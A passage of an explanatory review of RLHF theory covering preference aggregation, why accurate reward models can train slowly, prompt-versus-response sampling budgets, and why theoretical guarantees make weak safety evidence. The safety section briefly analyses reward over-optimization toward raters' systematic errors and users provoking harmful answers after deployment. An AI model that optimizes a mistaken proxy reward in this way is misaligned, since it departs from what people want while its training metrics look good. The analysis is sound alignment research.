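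Zhao, Dai and Awasthi respond that the assumed link between noise and strength of preference is mostly unverifiable. They also prove that the factor can grow to order m under a different formula, in which a response's chance of winning is proportional to its utility. Under that formula, multiplying every utility on a query by ten leaves the win rates unchanged, so one can't tell from comparisons which queries matter most.

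They suggest that backtracking in reasoning may be a compromise candidate like C, because it wastes words on easy problems but catches mistakes on hard ones. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracks with a correct answer that doesn't, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the labeler. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs, both with InstructGPT's labeling instructions and with a very short instruction.

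The test is small and has no human labelers. It also leaves out pairs where only one answer is correct. Backtracking should do better on those, but it may still lose most comparisons when they are included. Suppose backtracking gives a correct answer 80% of the time and the direct approach 60%, independently. If labelers choose the direct answer whenever both are right or both are wrong, backtracking wins only 32% of comparisons. If they declare a tie in those cases, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest for some tasks, it wins 32% and loses 12%.

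A more general remedy is to collect some numerical ratings. A known voting method keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of ratings that grows only as log² m. Meta's annotators and Ai2's judge had already supplied such ratings before this paper appeared, but both developers still trained on comparisons. Training on automatically checked answers, which also predates the paper, avoids the problem where such checks exist.

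### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be very slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually generates.

Suppose a policy gives responses A and B equally often and hardly ever gives C, and their true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0, which ranks only one of the three pairs correctly. The variance of the scores over the policy's responses is about 0.000025 for the accurate model and 0.25 for the inaccurate one. In policy-gradient training, the first update toward B is proportional to the gap between B's score and the average score, which is about 0.005 with the accurate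 model and 0.5 with the inaccurate one. The inaccurate model therefore improves the policy much faster at the start, though it never leads the policy to C.

Under the general theorem, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound is ten times higher. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues add that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

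This theorem applies to ordinary language-model policies but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Two other theorems assume a simpler policy with a separate parameter for every response. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The other shows that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, so a ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can mislead developers.

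The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, using a separate reward model in place of human judgment. It compared five learned reward models with a sixth made by compressing the true scores while keeping their order. The table shows how properties of these six models correlated with the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
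|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

Correlations over six points are imprecise, and the artificial sixth model accounts for much of the negative relation with accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. In the first couple of passes, training on some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall, so accuracy still matters for avoiding over-optimization.

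A developer can check for the problem by sampling responses from the model to be trained and measuring how much the reward model's scores vary. The closest known practice is in DAPO, which appeared in the same month. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes how DAPO filters out prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The reward variance on these prompts is zero, but DAPO's developers didn't need the theorem to see this, because GRPO's advantages are all zero there too.

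GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When a prompt's scores differ only slightly, this restores the size of the update but also magnifies any noise in those differences. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also held with GRPO.

### Prompts or responses

Tang, Chen and He, whose bound on reward errors came up under pessimism, also derive advice about spending. They ask how accurately a batch of n prompts, with K sampled responses to each, measures a policy's penalized objective. Their bound on the sampling error is proportional to

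1/√n + 1/√(nK).

If every response takes the same resources, a budget of 16,000 responses could cover 16,000 prompts once or 1,000 prompts 16 times. The bound is 2.5 times larger in the second case. The best K, the number of responses per prompt, is 1, because more responses to the same prompt don't make up for having fewer prompts.

In practice, a model can process a prompt once and reuse the result for several responses. If processing the prompt takes c times as much compute as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt, K, is c^(2/3), or 1 if that is larger. For a long document that takes eight times as much compute to process as a response takes to generate, K is four. A refined rule gives a larger K when responses to the same prompt vary more than prompts do.

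The same analysis gives a rule for clipping, which limits extreme log-ratios when estimating the KL penalty. Clipping reduces noise but changes the objective. With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the best threshold clips about 4.4% of responses, and this share falls as the batch grows.

These rules are for measuring a policy, and training it may require something different. GRPO and RLOO compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't work with K = 1. The rules minimize a worst-case bound, and the paper's main text doesn't test them experimentally. The paper dates from February 2026, after all the reports in the previous section's table, so the published version could not have influenced those models.

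### Guarantees as safety evidence

A company might want to cite one of these theorems when arguing that a model is safe to release. The theorem would support that argument only if its assumptions held for the model in question, and comparison data can test only some of them:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Whether comparisons can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers choose according to the reward that people really want | Labelers consistently prefer confident mistakes | No |
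| One reward describes all labelers | Groups of labelers want different things | Partly, if several people judge the same pair |
| The reward class contains the true reward | The network can't represent something labelers care about | Partly, through errors on new pairs |
| Prompts in use resemble those in training | Users try to provoke harmful answers | No, this requires records of actual use |

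When raters are systematically wrong, only the first assumption has to fail. Their choices can follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly but reflect a different reward from the one people want. The reward model then converges to the raters' reward, and every theorem still holds for that reward.

In the three-response example of over-optimization, C's learned reward was 2 and its true reward was 0. Raters can cause this gap if they consistently find an error in C convincing. With unlimited comparisons and β = 1, the trained policy is exactly optimal for the raters' reward, so the shortfall that the theorem bounds is zero. But training has made the model worse by the reward people want. Its penalized objective under that reward is 0.08, compared with 0.30 for the untrained reference policy and 0.42 for the best policy.

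The bound of Tang, Chen and He includes this kind of error, since it measures the reward model against a target reward. In the example, the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.63, and multiplying it by the coverage coefficient of 1.34 gives a bound of 0.84. The trained policy's reward is too high by 0.69, so the bound holds. But calculating the bound requires knowing the target reward, and the paper notes that this error typically can't be observed from preference labels.

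Li and colleagues warn that ignoring misspecification in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. Their proof relies on stability, meaning that changing one training example has little effect on the result. They note that a stable method also passes on biases in its data. If most raters make the same mistake, removing any one of them barely changes the result, so the mistake remains.

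The theory could still support a safety argument if there were independent evidence of how accurate the raters are. With a KL penalty, the quadratic bound limits the shortfall to e²/(2β) if the raters' reward is off by at most e on every response. Experts with more time or better tools could look for rater errors, but it is hard to establish by sampling that no response has an error larger than e.

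Changes in prompts are partly measurable. Tang, Chen and He separate coverage into one factor for prompts and another for the policy. If a dangerous type of request makes up 0.1% of labeled prompts but 10% of prompts after deployment, the prompt factor is about 3.3, so the bound on reward error more than triples. If labelers never saw such requests, the factor is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

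Even when all their assumptions hold, most of the guarantees cover only average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can be within 0.05 of the best on average while failing completely on 5% of prompts. That failure rate could be acceptable for summaries but not for requests about weapons. A safety argument would need a guarantee that covers the worst prompts, or at least one that bounds how often severe failures occur.

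### Influence that leaves no record

Most of the evidence that would show which assessment is right about large companies isn't public. When a reader of Lambert's newsletter Interconnects asked for research showing that PPO beats DPO on particular tasks, the reply was that such evidence is mostly "behind closed doors of big companies".

Theorists also move between universities and companies, or work for both. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* lists Eric Zhao at both Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley. If Google changed its labeling instructions because of this work, it might never report the change. Cohere's use of SRPO is visible because the company employed the method's inventors and named the method.

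Theory can also influence practice through advice. A theorist on a training team might recommend collecting comparisons from the newest model because of results on coverage, but an engineer who had seen old data stop helping might recommend the same thing. Meta's stated reason for preferring recent comparisons in Llama 3 is consistent with either origin.

Published credit can also overstate theory's influence, because a team may choose a loss by its benchmark results and look for a theoretical explanation when it writes the report. Dated records of what a team tried and why would be better evidence. Geng and Lambert's slides are a rare public example, since they show Ai2's preference data for Olmo 3 before and after the research result changed it. According to the slides, the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, converged on a similar approach to preference data, so Ai2 might have reached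 it without that research.
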